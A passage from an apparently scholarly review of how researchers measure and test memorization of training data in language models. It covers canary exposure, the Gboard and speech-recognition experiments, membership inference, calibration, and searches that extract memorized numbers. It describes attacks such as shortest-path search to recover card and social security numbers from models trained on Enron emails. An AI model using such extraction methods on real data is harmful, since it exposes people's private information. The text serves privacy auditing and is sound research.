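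Ramaswamy and colleagues planted only three canaries per group to avoid overwhelming the training data. A different allocation could have revealed more about single users without adding any devices. In one group, each canary was placed on 16 synthetic devices, with 200 copies on each device. The group's three canaries therefore used 48 devices, which could instead have carried 48 more single-device canaries.

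The team also regretted having only one training run, but repeating it was difficult because training took three weeks on real phones. This does not affect the probabilities above, because their randomness comes from drawing the canaries, not from training. But the effect could be stronger or weaker in another run. Part of it could also come from the canaries' individual words rather than their order.

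### Why 200 copies ranked worse than 14

On one device, the canaries with 200 copies mostly ranked further from 1 than those with 14 copies. The same happened with four devices, where the ranks were 263, 904 and 4,900 for 200 copies and 1, 16 and 762 for 14 copies. With 16 devices, all the canaries in both groups ranked first, so the groups can't be compared.

Chance is one explanation. If the two doses had the same effect, differences at least this consistent, in either direction, would appear in about 9% of experiments. However, most testers would expect 200 copies to have a stronger effect than 14, and the results show no sign of that.

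Clipping can explain why extra copies add little, but not why they would reduce memorization. This might happen because a device with 200 copies holds no other text. Its local training can lower the loss by making the canary's five words more likely in every context, and updates from other devices would tend to undo that change. On a device that also holds ordinary sentences, the model has to learn when to predict those words. The experiment cannot test this explanation because it changed the number of copies and the amount of ordinary text together.

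### How far the experiment overstates the risk

Ramaswamy and colleagues intended their tests to overestimate memorization, partly by repeating the same random phrase more often than real users would. Few people would type it in every sentence on their phone. Both tests also assume an attacker who already knows some or all of the phrase.

The synthetic devices also took part 10 to 100 times as often as real phones. They were always available, while a real phone joins only when it is idle, charging and on an unmetered Wi-Fi network. They ignored the scheduling system that lowers a phone's priority after it has taken part. The team's best estimate of the training population was four million phones, which means each phone took part in about ten rounds on average, compared with 1,150 for a synthetic device.

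The published settings allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. After averaging over 20,000 devices, one clipped update can move the model by at most 0.00004, and the noise added in any one direction has a standard deviation of 0.000032. Updates in the same direction add up in proportion to the number of rounds, while random noise grows only with the square root of that number. Over 2,000 rounds, the standard deviation of the noise reaches about 0.0014. A synthetic device could contribute up to 0.046, or 32 times that amount, while a real phone in ten rounds could contribute at most 0.0004, or about a quarter of it. This estimate ignores the effect of each update on later ones, but it suggests that the same phrase on a real phone would leave a much weaker trace.

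The experiment could understate the risk for other reasons. Neither test inspects the model's parameters, but an attacker could, because Google sends the keyboard model to millions of phones and cannot realistically control who examines it. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that research on federated learning has focused too much on planted phrases, including those in the Gboard experiment, and so probably underestimates how much training text models retain.

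The test runs on the complete system, so it can detect software bugs and broken assumptions. A mathematical proof would miss these because it applies only if its assumptions hold.

### From an empirical test to a formal guarantee

The Gboard model was trained with techniques from differential privacy but had no formal guarantee. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated that epsilon would be 5.36 for a population of four million devices, or 9.86 for two million, if the server chose devices uniformly at random. They did not claim either value because the server could not verify the population size or that the sampling was uniform.

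Google later replaced the training method with an algorithm called DP-FTRL. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) announced a Spanish keyboard model trained this way. DP-FTRL adds noise that partly cancels out from round to round, and its privacy guarantee depends on limiting how often each device takes part, not on selecting devices at random. A device can enforce that limit itself by remembering when it last participated. McMahan and Thakurta say that the earlier model's privacy advantages had been tested empirically but that the model lacked a meaningful formal guarantee.

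The new guarantee has a value of 0.81 under a variant of differential privacy in which smaller values mean stronger protection. By the standard conversion, this corresponds to an epsilon of about 7.5 with a delta (the allowance for cases that exceed the limit) of one in a million.

*Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reported that all of Gboard's neural next-word models now had formal differential privacy guarantees. Google also required such guarantees for new keyboard language models trained by federated learning, according to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023).

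These guarantees limit the influence of one device and give much weaker protection to phrases that several people share. In an example from Ramaswamy and colleagues, a per-user guarantee with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in 100 million weakens to an epsilon of 16 and a delta of 0.53 for a group of 16 users, which is almost no protection. The keyboard team also notes that learning a phrase may be desirable if enough people use it, for example to serve smaller language communities well.

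### Speech recognition

Speech recognizers often include a language model to help choose between words that sound alike. *Detecting Unintended Memorization in Language-Model-Fused ASR* (Huang, Chien and colleagues, 2022) tested such a system at Google, using about 300 million training examples that the company also used for its production models. The canaries were strings of six random letters.

A user of this system receives only the best transcript, without probabilities, so the team could not rank the canaries by log-perplexity. Instead, they converted the canaries to synthetic speech and measured how many words the recognizer got wrong. For comparison, they trained another language model on different random strings in the same format. This control separates memorization of particular strings from learning the format.

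For canaries that appeared once in the training data, the error rate was 20.5%, compared with 24.2% for the control. The team could detect the effect of a single appearance partly because it averaged over 16,384 canaries. Clipping each example's influence during training reduced the relative difference from 15.5% to 3.6% without noticeably harming recognition of ordinary voice searches. Clipping reduced the difference much less for canaries that appeared 16 or 32 times.

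In a second test, the team tried to identify individual canaries that were in the training data. They added noise to the last part of each recording so that the recognizer had to rely more on its language model, and predicted that a string was in the training data if the transcript was perfect. Of these positive predictions, 58% were correct for canaries that appeared once and about 80% for canaries that appeared eight times, compared with 50% for guessing.

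Later work returned to ranks, using the character error rate, which measures how much a transcript differs from the correct text, instead of log-perplexity. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, ranked each canary against 20,000 recordings kept out of training. They studied speech recognizers that had no separate language model and were fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, a public collection of audiobook recordings.

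Their first canaries were random words spoken at normal speed, and exposure was low. The recognizers could transcribe new recordings of the same kind almost as well as the canaries, so memorization could improve the score only slightly. The researchers then sped the recordings up fourfold. A recognizer that had not trained on any fast speech failed almost completely on these, so an accurate transcript pointed to memorization. Canaries that appeared 16 times in training almost always reached the maximum exposure of 14.3 in the larger model, which had 600 million parameters. The test at normal speed had therefore been too insensitive to detect the memorization.

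In *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better*, Wang, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) used the fast canaries to test a less computationally demanding form of clipping, which limits the average update from each processor instead of the update from each example. Without clipping, exposure averaged 4.8 for canaries that appeared once and 13.2 for those that appeared eight times. With clipping, average exposure was 1.0 for canaries that appeared up to four times, and the standard deviation across the 20 canaries was zero.

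That lack of variation is suspicious, because the exposures of 20 unlearned canaries should differ by chance. The researchers found that the clipped model produced empty transcripts for the fast canaries. If it did the same for the comparison recordings, all the scores tied, and an exposure of 1.0 would mean only that the ranking placed ties in the middle. The result shows that the canaries did not appear in the output, but it does not rule out that training on them affected the model.

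The same researchers tried this clipping on models trained with Google voice search recordings, and it reduced one model's word error rate from 4.0% to 3.8%. They measured exposure only on the LibriSpeech model, so the evidence about memorization doesn't come from product data.

### Recent language models

Developers of large general-purpose models more often report whether a model reproduces text than where a phrase ranks. Schwarzschild and colleagues note that Google tested whether planted canaries could be recovered from PaLM 2, and that for the later Gemini 1.5 and Gemma 2 it measured how often the models reproduced sampled training passages, exactly or approximately.

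*MADLAD-400* (2023) introduced a multilingual dataset and translation models trained on it. Its developers planted 1,945,631 canaries, about 0.0026% of the training data, which they made by randomly altering real text. They intended the canaries for future research, but tested memorization themselves on ordinary training passages, 2,000 for each language. In the setting where the model copies text within one language, they found no verbatim memorization in 257 of the 370 languages tested.

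The developers of the open language model Apertus planted passages from Project Gutenberg books between 1 and 128 times during its main training. *Apertus* (2025) reports that continuations from the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models overlapped with the planted passages no more than with passages kept out of training, however often the planted passages were repeated. This is good evidence against verbatim copying under the prompts tested, but overlap is a less sensitive measure of influence than rank. In the Gboard experiment, beam search found none of the canaries that appeared once on each of 16 devices, so they would have looked equally safe by this standard.

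## Phrases that were already in the training data

Planted canaries stand in for the secrets that people type into emails and messages. A tester can also rank a real phrase from the training data, but Lemma 1 no longer determines the false positive rate, because the phrase is not a random draw. The rank can still be informative if the phrase is close to a random draw, as a card number is, or if the tester finds a fair comparison.

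### Fluent text outranks random words

An ordinary sentence outranks random word strings even if the model never trained on it. The keyboard models of Thakkar and colleagues had a test perplexity of about 58, so they gave each word of new text a probability of roughly 1 in 58. A four-word suffix of average difficulty has a probability of 1 in 58⁴, or about 1 in 11 million. At most 11 million of the 10¹⁶ possible suffixes can be at least that likely, and fewer than one in 400 random samples of two million suffixes would include any of them. The new sentence would almost always rank first, which would count as memorization if it were a canary.

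The table compares three phrases that might all occur in one person's email. The tester ranks each phrase against two million random alternatives.

| Phrase | Random alternatives | Chance of rank 1 if the model had not trained on the email |
|---|---|---|
| "once in a blue moon" | four words after "once" | nearly certain |
| "dns scoring investigate compact auto" | four words after "dns" | 1 in 2,000,001 |
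| "my card number is" and sixteen digits | sixteen digits after "is" | 1 in 2,000,001, if the digits are random |

The idiom ranks first because many other people use it, so deleting this one email would not change its rank. The random canary does not appear in other people's writing. The fluent sentence containing the card number does not improve the number's rank, because every alternative follows the same opening words and the score covers only the digits.

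### Card and social security numbers in the Enron emails

*The Secret Sharer* includes an experiment on secrets that were already in the training data. The data came from several hundred thousand emails between employees of the energy company Enron. A US regulator released the emails during an investigation, and some of them contained credit card or social security numbers. Carlini and colleagues removed attachments, quoted messages, automatic emails and company-wide announcements. They then trained a separate character-level model for each person who had sent at least one secret, using between 1.7 and 5.6 megabytes of that person's text.

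The table gives the results for all ten secrets. The ranks are calculated from the exposures, assuming that each of the nine or sixteen digits could take any value.

| Sender | Secret | Estimated exposure | Implied rank | Extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | card | 52 | 2 | yes |
| B | social security | 13 | 122,000 | no |
| B | social security | 16 | 15,000 | no |
| C | social security | 10 | 977,000 | no |
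| C | social security | 22 | 240 | no |
| D | social security | 32 | 1 | yes |
| F | social security | 13 | 122,000 | no |
| F | card | 36 | 146,000 | no |
| G | card | 29 | 19 million | no |
| G | card | 48 | 36 | yes |

A search for the likeliest number recovered three of the ten. Sender F's card had a larger exposure than sender D's social security number, but the search could recover only the social security number, because there are ten million times as many sixteen-digit numbers as nine-digit ones. The ranks implied by the exposures are rough. Sender D's exposure of 32 is above the maximum of 29.9 for nine digits, which is possible only because the exposure was estimated from a fitted curve. The search also found another card whose implied rank was 36, although the likeliest number should have rank 1.

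A random number would reach even the smallest exposure, 10, only once in 1,024 times. The experiment therefore shows that models can retain secrets that occur naturally in their data. It is weaker evidence of how readily they do so, because Carlini and colleagues did not report how often each number appeared in the sender's emails. They also did not rank the numbers using the other senders' models, which would have shown how each number scored without training on that sender's emails.

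### How close real numbers come to a random draw

A number in a fixed format suits the rank test because the tester can list every alternative, and in ordinary language one string of digits is not much more likely than another. But the numbers in actual use are not quite uniformly distributed. The first digits of a card number identify the bank that issued it, and the last is a check digit calculated from the others. Social security numbers issued before 2011 begin with three digits that depend on where the holder applied.

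A model can learn these patterns without learning a complete number. Suppose a sender's emails contain several social security numbers from one area, and the model learns only their first three digits. If it ranks the million numbers that start with those digits above all others, each of them has an exposure of at least 10. This effect could easily account for three of the Enron social security numbers, which had exposures of 10, 13 and 13. Learning only the first six digits of a card would give an exposure of at least 19.9, and all four Enron cards exceeded that by nine points or more. A stricter test would compare a card only with valid numbers from the same bank, which would leave a billion alternatives because six digits are fixed and the check determines one more.

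Some famous numbers may also already be in the training data. *The Secret Sharer* opens with a model that completes "My social security number is 078-05-1120", a sentence the researchers had added to its training data. A wallet manufacturer printed that number on sample cards in 1938, and thousands of people went on to use it as their own. The number's fame hardly matters for a small model trained on financial news, but a model trained on the web could assign it a high probability without having been trained on anybody's private email.

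Hashes come closer to a random draw. A hash function turns a file into a fixed-length string that looks random, and programmers often post these strings online. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) collected hashes from the Stack Exchange pages in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They compared the model's loss on each hash with its loss on random strings in the same format.

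Hashes that occurred more than about 90 times reliably scored at least two standard deviations better than the random strings, which corresponds to an exposure of about 5.5 if scores are normally distributed. One 128-character hash occurred only 12 times but scored ten standard deviations better. Two others occurred often but scored weakly, because each one's copies were concentrated in a single document and so appeared in fewer training batches. These results extend the Enron finding to a far larger model, although a hash that appears on many pages can't be used to show that the model trained on any particular page.

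### Why later texts are not a fair comparison

Prose has no list of equally likely alternatives to rank it against. For comparison, testers have often used texts published after the developer finished collecting training data, which the model cannot have trained on. Zhang and colleagues argue that this comparison cannot establish a false positive rate. Newer articles mention later events and may differ in topic or style, so a model could assign a higher probability to an older article without having trained on it. On several published benchmarks, simple classifiers that did not use the model separated the two groups better than the membership tests did.

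Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff makes the groups more alike, but it also makes the test weaker and narrower. One study compared papers posted on the preprint server arXiv in the month before the February 2023 cutoff of the OpenLLaMA model with papers from the month after. If the developers had downloaded the arXiv training data a year before the cutoff, neither group would have been in it. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, and the method can't test older texts.

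An author could instead compare a published article with its unpublished drafts. But the final version is usually more polished, which could improve its score. Publication also changes the rest of the training data, because other people quote and discuss the article, as in the Harry Potter example.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues recommend that publishers add a random identifier to an article before posting it. Wei and colleagues tested a similar idea by adding the same random string to many documents. In small models trained on 100 million tokens, detection improved as the number of marked documents rose to about 200, then levelled off. Longer strings were easier to detect because averaging over more characters narrowed the spread of scores among the alternatives. The method cannot help with text that is already public, and a developer who notices the strings can remove them.

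### Tossing a coin over real documents

A tester who controls training can make a fair comparison with real text by randomly choosing which documents to add to the training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a 50-billion-token stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with published training data. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents matched for source, length and difficulty, then chose one document from each pair at random to insert. The control was the developer's own model, which had trained on the same data in the same order without the insertions.

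When a document that was new to the model was inserted once, it gained more probability than its untrained partner in 85% of pairs, but the partners gained too. Scientific papers that the model had never trained on became about 4.3% likelier per token, apparently because it had trained on thousands of similar papers. Training on a paper itself added only another 2.3%. When the researchers compared 13 untrained papers with untrained posts from Stack Exchange, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. This supports the objection to unmatched comparisons, and adding more documents would not remove the error.

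Other researchers have tried to limit statistically how often tests wrongly flag text as training data. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, built a method that works on top of existing membership tests and controls the expected share of errors among the records it flags. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) aims for a similar guarantee for sets of texts. Banaei and colleagues applied a standard procedure of this type and note that it depends on suitable known non-members, a requirement that Zhang and colleagues consider hard to meet. With the expected share of errors limited to 5%, the procedure, applied to Banaei and colleagues' main score, identified none of the inserted documents, even when half the candidates were in the training data.

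### Calibration with a second model

Calibration corrects for the fact that some texts are easy to predict. The tester scores the phrase with a second model that did not train on it, called the reference model, and subtracts:

calibrated score = log-perplexity under the tested model − log-perplexity under the reference model

If the tested model and the reference model both give "in a blue moon" a log-perplexity of 10 bits, its calibrated score is 0. If a random canary has 30 bits under the tested model and 60 under the reference model, its calibrated score is −30. Ranking by calibrated score puts the canary ahead of the idiom, as a test of memorization should, even though the idiom has the lower log-perplexity.

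Calibration also helps with planted canaries, since it removes the advantage of suffixes that contain common words. Lemma 1 still applies if the reference model is also independent of the draw. For a phrase that somebody wrote, calibration makes the comparison fairer, but the false positive rate is still unknown.

The benefit depends on how closely the reference model resembles the tested one. Banaei and colleagues tried several reference models, and the table below shows their results. The middle column gives the probability that an inserted document scores better than one kept out, where guessing would give 0.5. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting training on a whole collection, at a false positive rate of 5%.

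| Reference model | Chance of correct order | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.52 | not given |
| the same model before this training stage | 0.60 | 87 |
| a model trained on the original data in another order | 0.75 | 14 |
| the exact control | 0.77 | 13 |

A good reference model therefore makes a large difference, but it requires a second training run on nearly the same data. Outsiders rarely have that data, and few could afford the run for a large model. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes a workaround: training the reference model on text generated by the tested model. The paper's own method concentrates on positions where the tested model predicts the wrong token, because the evidence of training is stronger there. This method does not require training a reference model.

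Even with the exact control, single documents were hard to identify. With one threshold for all sources, the test detected 3.8% of inserted documents at a false positive rate of 1%. The rest of the inserted text had shifted the scores of untrained documents by very different amounts, and subtracting the control's score does not remove those shifts.

Near-copies cause a more severe failure. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters on news articles, many of which appear on several sites with small edits. They calibrated their test with reference models that had trained on neither the article nor its near-copies, and set the false positive rate to 1%. When the tested model had trained on near-copies but not on the article itself, the test still flagged 99.7% of such articles as training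 data. Removing the closest copies and retraining did not solve the problem. Paraphrases had a much smaller effect, so the cause was mainly shared wording. The test detected that the model had trained on the story but could not distinguish between versions. An auditor who tests a paragraph from an email would face the same problem if other people had quoted it.

Someone could also cause such errors on purpose. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that planted texts can produce a false positive even under a looser definition that counts near-copies as members.

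### Neighbouring texts in place of a second model

Another way to estimate how a phrase would score if the model had not trained on it is to use the tested model to score similar examples that it did not train on. *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* develops this idea for images. The similar examples, called neighbours, come from either held-out data or an image generator. No rule determines in advance how close they should be to the target. They must be close enough to be equally difficult, but if they are too close, memorization of the target also improves their scores, which hides the effect.

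On a standard set of small images, the best version of the method identified 85% of the deliberately mislabelled training images at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Reference models identified 97%, and a method without calibration for each image identified 23%. But the best version scores the neighbours with a copy of the model saved early in training, which an outside tester would not usually have.

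The researchers left language models to future work, though Mattern and colleagues had earlier compared texts with synthetic variations of those texts. Liu and colleagues used this kind of comparison in their news experiment. With the false positive rate set to 5%, the comparison wrongly flagged 58% of articles whose near-copies were in the training data. Most of the other scores wrongly flagged more, but 58% is still far too many to support a claim about one article.

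### Ranking real travel records

The same difficulty arises outside language. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a phone user will go next. A sequence of random locations is an implausible journey, so a model would rank almost any real journey ahead of it, just as it ranks a fluent sentence ahead of random words. The researchers instead grouped three-day records by pattern of movement, regardless of location. They trained on one record from each of 2,000 groups and ranked it against at least 100 similar records kept out of training.

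For a simple recurrent network, the median exposure was 4.19 in data from Shenzhen, 1.79 in data from Shanghai and 5.64 in data from a Japanese city. Chance alone would give a median of about 1. In the Japanese data, 89% of the training records ranked in the top tenth of their comparison sets.

These figures probably reflect some memorization, but the chance baseline is not exact. The researchers trained on the most central record in each group instead of drawing one at random, and a typical record may be easier to predict even for a model that was not trained on it. Some places in the comparison records may also never have appeared in training, so a model could rank the training records higher because it had learned their places, without having learned the journeys. Drawing one record at random from each group would have solved the first problem, and a reference model could have helped to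 measure the second.

Another comparison had the opposite bias. The researchers replaced four-hour stretches of a record with altered versions, including some in which the person stayed in one place throughout. The real records mostly had rank shares between 0.6 and 1, meaning the model gave most of the altered versions a higher probability. In a fair comparison, the rank shares of records with no influence on the model should be spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the alterations had probably made the journeys easier to predict. The low exposures in this test are therefore weak evidence that the model had not memorized the original stretches.

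Kouam and colleagues also planted a random journey in the training data and ranked it against 10,000 others. Its exposure did not consistently match that of real records across the seven models they tested. Each model had only one planted journey, so chance could explain part of the mismatch. But the two tests also measure different things, because real journeys consist largely of the patterns the model is meant to learn, which random journeys lack.

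## Whether a top-ranked phrase can be recovered

A model can leak a memorized phrase in three ways. An attacker who already has the phrase can confirm that it influenced the model. An attacker who knows only the phrase's format can search for the version to which the model assigns the highest probability. The model can also output the phrase in ordinary use. The random-sampling test measures only how well an attacker could confirm a guess.

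| What happens | What the attacker must already know | What the attacker needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker confirms a guess | the whole phrase | the probabilities of the phrase and some alternatives |
| The attacker searches for the phrase | its length, and its format or opening words | the probabilities of many partial phrases |
| The model writes the phrase | some opening words, perhaps typed by chance | ordinary output |

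An attacker may be able to pick a phrase out of a short list even when a search of all possible phrases would miss it. Suppose a nine-digit number has an exposure of 10. About 977,000 of the billion possible numbers score at least as well, so a search for the likeliest one would return the wrong number. But an attacker who had narrowed the possibilities to the true number and nine random ones could pick it out 99% of the time, because each wrong number has a 1 in 1,024 chance of outranking it.

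In ordinary use, recovering a phrase depends heavily on how much of its beginning the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues trained a model on the social security number 078-05-1120, and it completed the number whenever they supplied the first two to four digits. An attacker might be able to guess the first three digits of an older number from where the holder applied.

### Searching for the likeliest phrase

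Scoring every candidate is practical only when there are few of them. *The Secret Sharer* introduced a faster search based on Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network. The search treats each partial phrase as a point on a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the branch's length is that token's negative log-probability. The total distance to a complete phrase is therefore its log-perplexity, so the shortest route leads to the most likely phrase.

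The search keeps a list of partial phrases and always extends the one with the lowest total so far. Adding a token can never reduce the total, so the first complete phrase to reach the top of the list must be the most likely one.

Suppose a model has memorized the two-digit code 28. It gives 0 a probability of 0.5 as the first digit, but then treats all ten second digits as equally likely, so each code starting with 0 has a probability of 0.05 (4.32 bits). It gives 2 a probability of only 0.2 as the first digit, but then gives 8 a probability of 0.9, so 28 has a probability of 0.18 (2.47 bits).

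The search extends 0 first because it has the lowest total, 1 bit. Each resulting code totals 4.32 bits, so the search extends 2 next, which has a total of 2.32 bits, and reaches 28 at 2.47 bits. If the other eight first digits are equally likely, each already totals 4.74 bits, so the search can stop without extending them.

Carlini and colleagues tried this on a model trained on financial news with one nine-digit canary. The search found the canary in about 100,000 queries, compared with a billion for a full count. (Elsewhere they give a figure of 10,000 for canaries with an exposure above 30.)

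The search is fast because it extends only partial phrases that are at least as likely as the canary. For a canary with a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits, as in the earlier nine-digit example, no more than about 25,000 partial phrases of any given length can be that likely. Across all lengths, that makes at most about 113,000 extensions, which is close to the published figure. If a model assigned every number the same probability, the search would have to extend every partial phrase.

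Because a graphics processor can evaluate thousands of inputs at once, the team extended many partial phrases at a time. This made the search 50 to 500 times faster, but the first complete phrase was no longer guaranteed to be the most likely, so they ran the search for twice as many steps and kept the most likely phrase they found. Recovering the Enron secrets took a few hours with a local copy of the model, and an attack on a remote service would probably take longer.

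### The exposure needed for the search to succeed

When Carlini and colleagues searched for a canary from a space of about 2³⁰ possibilities, they always found it at estimated exposures above 33 and never below 31. The models had the same test accuracy but were trained with different settings and different numbers of copies of the canary.

This result nearly follows from the definitions, because the search succeeds only if the canary ranks first, which means a true exposure of 30. The experiment therefore mainly confirms that the search works. It does not give a threshold for other kinds of secret, because the exposure needed for rank 1 depends on the number of possibilities.

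| Secret | Possibilities | Exposure at rank 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Four-digit code | 10,000 | 13.3 |
| Nine-digit number | 1 billion | 29.9 |
| Three words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10¹² | 39.9 |
| Sixteen-digit number | 10¹⁶ | 53.2 |
| Eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735 | 2.6 × 10⁴³ | 144.2 |

An exposure of 60 would be more than enough to extract a card number, but it was not enough to extract the canary in one of the team's experiments with random words.

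The threshold also applies only if the attacker wants a single answer. The same search can continue past the most likely phrase and list others in order. An attacker who can test 1,000 candidates, for example by trying card numbers, will succeed if the secret ranks in the first 1,000. This lowers the required exposure by about 10 points, from 30 to 20 for a nine-digit number. The search did not recover one Enron social security number with an implied rank of about 240, but a slightly more persistent attacker might have found it.

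### Why the model may not write its top-ranked phrase

In the nine-digit example, greedy decoding missed the top-ranked canary, which began with 2, because the most likely first digit was 0. In the two-digit example, it would also start with 0 and produce a code with a probability of 0.05, missing 28, which is more than three times as likely.

Most chat services choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the code can appear even if its first digit is less likely than another. A model sampled this way would write 28 in 18% of attempts. When phrases are longer, even the most likely one can be rare. A log-perplexity of 14.63 bits corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 25,000, so a user would need around 17,600 attempts for a 50% chance of seeing the nine-digit canary. The user would also need some way to recognize it among thousands of wrong numbers. The shortest-path search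 avoids this problem because it returns only the canary.

### Why random sampling flags more canaries than beam search

In the Stack Overflow simulations, whenever a model ranked any canaries first, beam search found fewer canaries than the model had ranked first. One reason is that a canary can rank first in a sample while millions or even billions of unsampled suffixes rank ahead of it.

Beam search can also miss a canary that is the likeliest phrase overall. It keeps only five partial phrases at each step, so it drops the canary if the canary's opening is not among the five likeliest. Starting from "dns", it can find "dns scoring investigate compact auto" only if "scoring" is one of the five likeliest next words in a vocabulary of about 10,000.

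Thakkar and colleagues claim that if random sampling does not flag a canary, beam search "will almost certainly not" find it, because beam search requires less knowledge of the canary. Having less knowledge makes the attacker's task harder, but that alone does not prove that any canary the search finds would also rank first. They acknowledge that contrived exceptions are possible but expect them to be very rare, given the log-perplexities that trained models typically assign to random phrases.

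A rough calculation supports them. Suppose the most likely next word has a probability of at least 5% after every opening that beam search keeps. The best four-word continuation then has a probability of at least 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. No more than 160,000 suffixes can be that likely, so the chance that two million random draws from the 10¹⁶ possible suffixes include one of them is about 1 in 31,000. For three-word suffixes, the chance is at most 1.6%. A canary that beam search returned as its top answer would therefore almost always rank first in the sample too.

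The 5% assumption seems reasonable for models that predicted the next word correctly about 24% of the time, but their predictions may be less certain after random words. If we assume 1% instead, the limit is 2% for four-word suffixes and too weak to be useful for three-word suffixes. The limits also apply only to the top answer, while Ramaswamy and colleagues counted any canary among the top five.

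The published experiments are consistent with the claim but do not test it well. For most of the simulated models, only the total for each test is available, so a canary found only by beam search would not show up in the results. In the two models trained with clipping for ten passes on grouped data, no canary ranked first and beam search found none, but these models had probably retained too little for beam search to find anything.

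In the Gboard experiment, seven of the 27 canaries ranked first and beam search found seven, and the two counts matched in every group of canaries. The only group with mixed results had ranks of 1, 16 and 762, and beam search found one of the three, presumably the one that ranked first. If so, beam search found none of the 20 canaries that ranked lower. The true rate at which it finds such canaries could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, so the calculation is stronger evidence than the data.

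### Codes that ranked first but did not appear

In Schwarzschild and colleagues' screenshot experiments, four models of different sizes learned 72 codes in each of three sets of training runs, giving 216 results per model at each dose. The screenshots did not show the codes in training or testing, so the models had to recall them. The researchers ranked each code among 20,000 candidates, then checked separately whether greedy decoding produced it exactly.

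Codes that appeared once or twice in training sometimes ranked first, but no model reproduced any of them. At eight appearances, between 28.2% and 99.5% of codes ranked first, depending on the model, and the models reproduced between zero and 63.9% of the codes. At 32 appearances, every code ranked first and the models reproduced at least 96.3% of them, and at 128 appearances the models reproduced every code.

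The gap was especially large for the 32-billion-parameter model. At 16 appearances, 199 of its 216 results were at the exposure ceiling, but it reproduced only 73 codes. So at least 126 of the 199 top-ranked codes (63%) did not appear in its output.

Small errors in recall could produce a gap of this size. Greedy decoding recovers a code only if every character is right, and each code has eight random characters after its three-letter tag. If a model got each random character right 87% of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce about a third of the codes. It could still rank most of the codes ahead of 19,999 random decoys, because few decoys would share more than a character or two with the true code.

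The researchers caution that other prompts or decoding methods might recover codes that their prompts and greedy decoding missed. A systematic search could also find a code that greedy decoding misses, provided the code ranks near 1 among all 8.8 trillion possibilities and not only in the sample.

### Estimating how often a model would produce a text

A test with greedy decoding makes one attempt and gives a yes-or-no answer. Probabilistic extraction instead allows repeated attempts. The attacker supplies the opening of a training document, and the model samples a continuation on each attempt. Hayes and colleagues use this method to convert a text's probability into a number of attempts.

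Greedy decoding can miss a text that is easy to extract. In one example, Pythia 12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, received the first 50 tokens of a training document. Greedy decoding reproduced the next 36 tokens. The correct 37th token was only the second most likely, so greedy decoding chose another and the rest of the output diverged. When the model sampled from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, it had a 16.2% chance of producing the next 50 tokens correctly. Four attempts would give an attacker about an even chance of success.

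The researchers also tested 10,000 Enron emails from the models' training data. With greedy decoding, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model reproduced 1.3% of the passages and the 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 3.07%. With unlimited sampling, the shares rose to 9.04% and 16.07%. These are the maximum shares because sampling drew only from the 40 most likely tokens at each step, so a passage containing a token outside those 40 could never appear.

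Greedy decoding can also overstate what an ordinary user would see. With the smaller model, a user would need about 170 attempts per passage before the share of passages with a 99.9% chance of appearing matched the share reproduced by greedy decoding. The choice of measure can reverse a comparison between models. Pythia 1B reproduced more passages than GPT-Neo 1.3B with greedy decoding, but fewer with repeated sampling.

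Other researchers have since adopted or extended the method. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) includes it in a general framework for privacy audits, and *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) adapts it to models that do not have to generate text from left to right. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) deals with near-copies. A long passage has so many slight variations that adding up their probabilities directly takes too much computation.

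### Why rank does not suit open-ended text

Hayes and colleagues considered using rank but decided against it for ordinary passages. Unlike card numbers, which have a fixed format and a limited set of alternatives, possible 50-token passages are too numerous to list and score. The researchers also found that a fitted curve could not replace the full list. For each of five Enron emails, they generated 1,000 continuations and plotted their perplexities. A skew-normal curve fitted all five distributions poorly, and the shapes differed between emails.

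The stronger objection is that there is no limited set of alternatives. The poor fit is less conclusive because the model generated the continuations, while Carlini's team fitted the curve to alternatives drawn uniformly. But uniform sampling would not solve the problem, since almost any fluent passage would outrank random tokens.

Generation probability has a related weakness, because a model may produce a predictable text without having memorized it. To check for this, Hayes and colleagues compared the Enron emails with unseen emails from a spam-filtering dataset. Of the Enron passages, 4.4% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 0.3% of the unseen passages. The gap suggests memorization, but the two collections may also differ in how predictable they are.

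In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) made the comparison stricter by matching training texts with similar texts that the model had not trained on. They rank each training text among these controls and divide its rank by the number of texts in the set, including itself, to get a p-value. This p-value is valid for a canary because the canary is drawn at random, but for real text its validity depends on how well the controls match. When the controls are newer Wikipedia articles, the earlier objection to comparing texts from different dates still applies.

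The matched comparison showed that short passages can be misleading. OLMo 2 32B, an open model, correctly completed the next ten tokens for 7.54% of the Wikipedia passages in its training data and 1.84% of those outside it.

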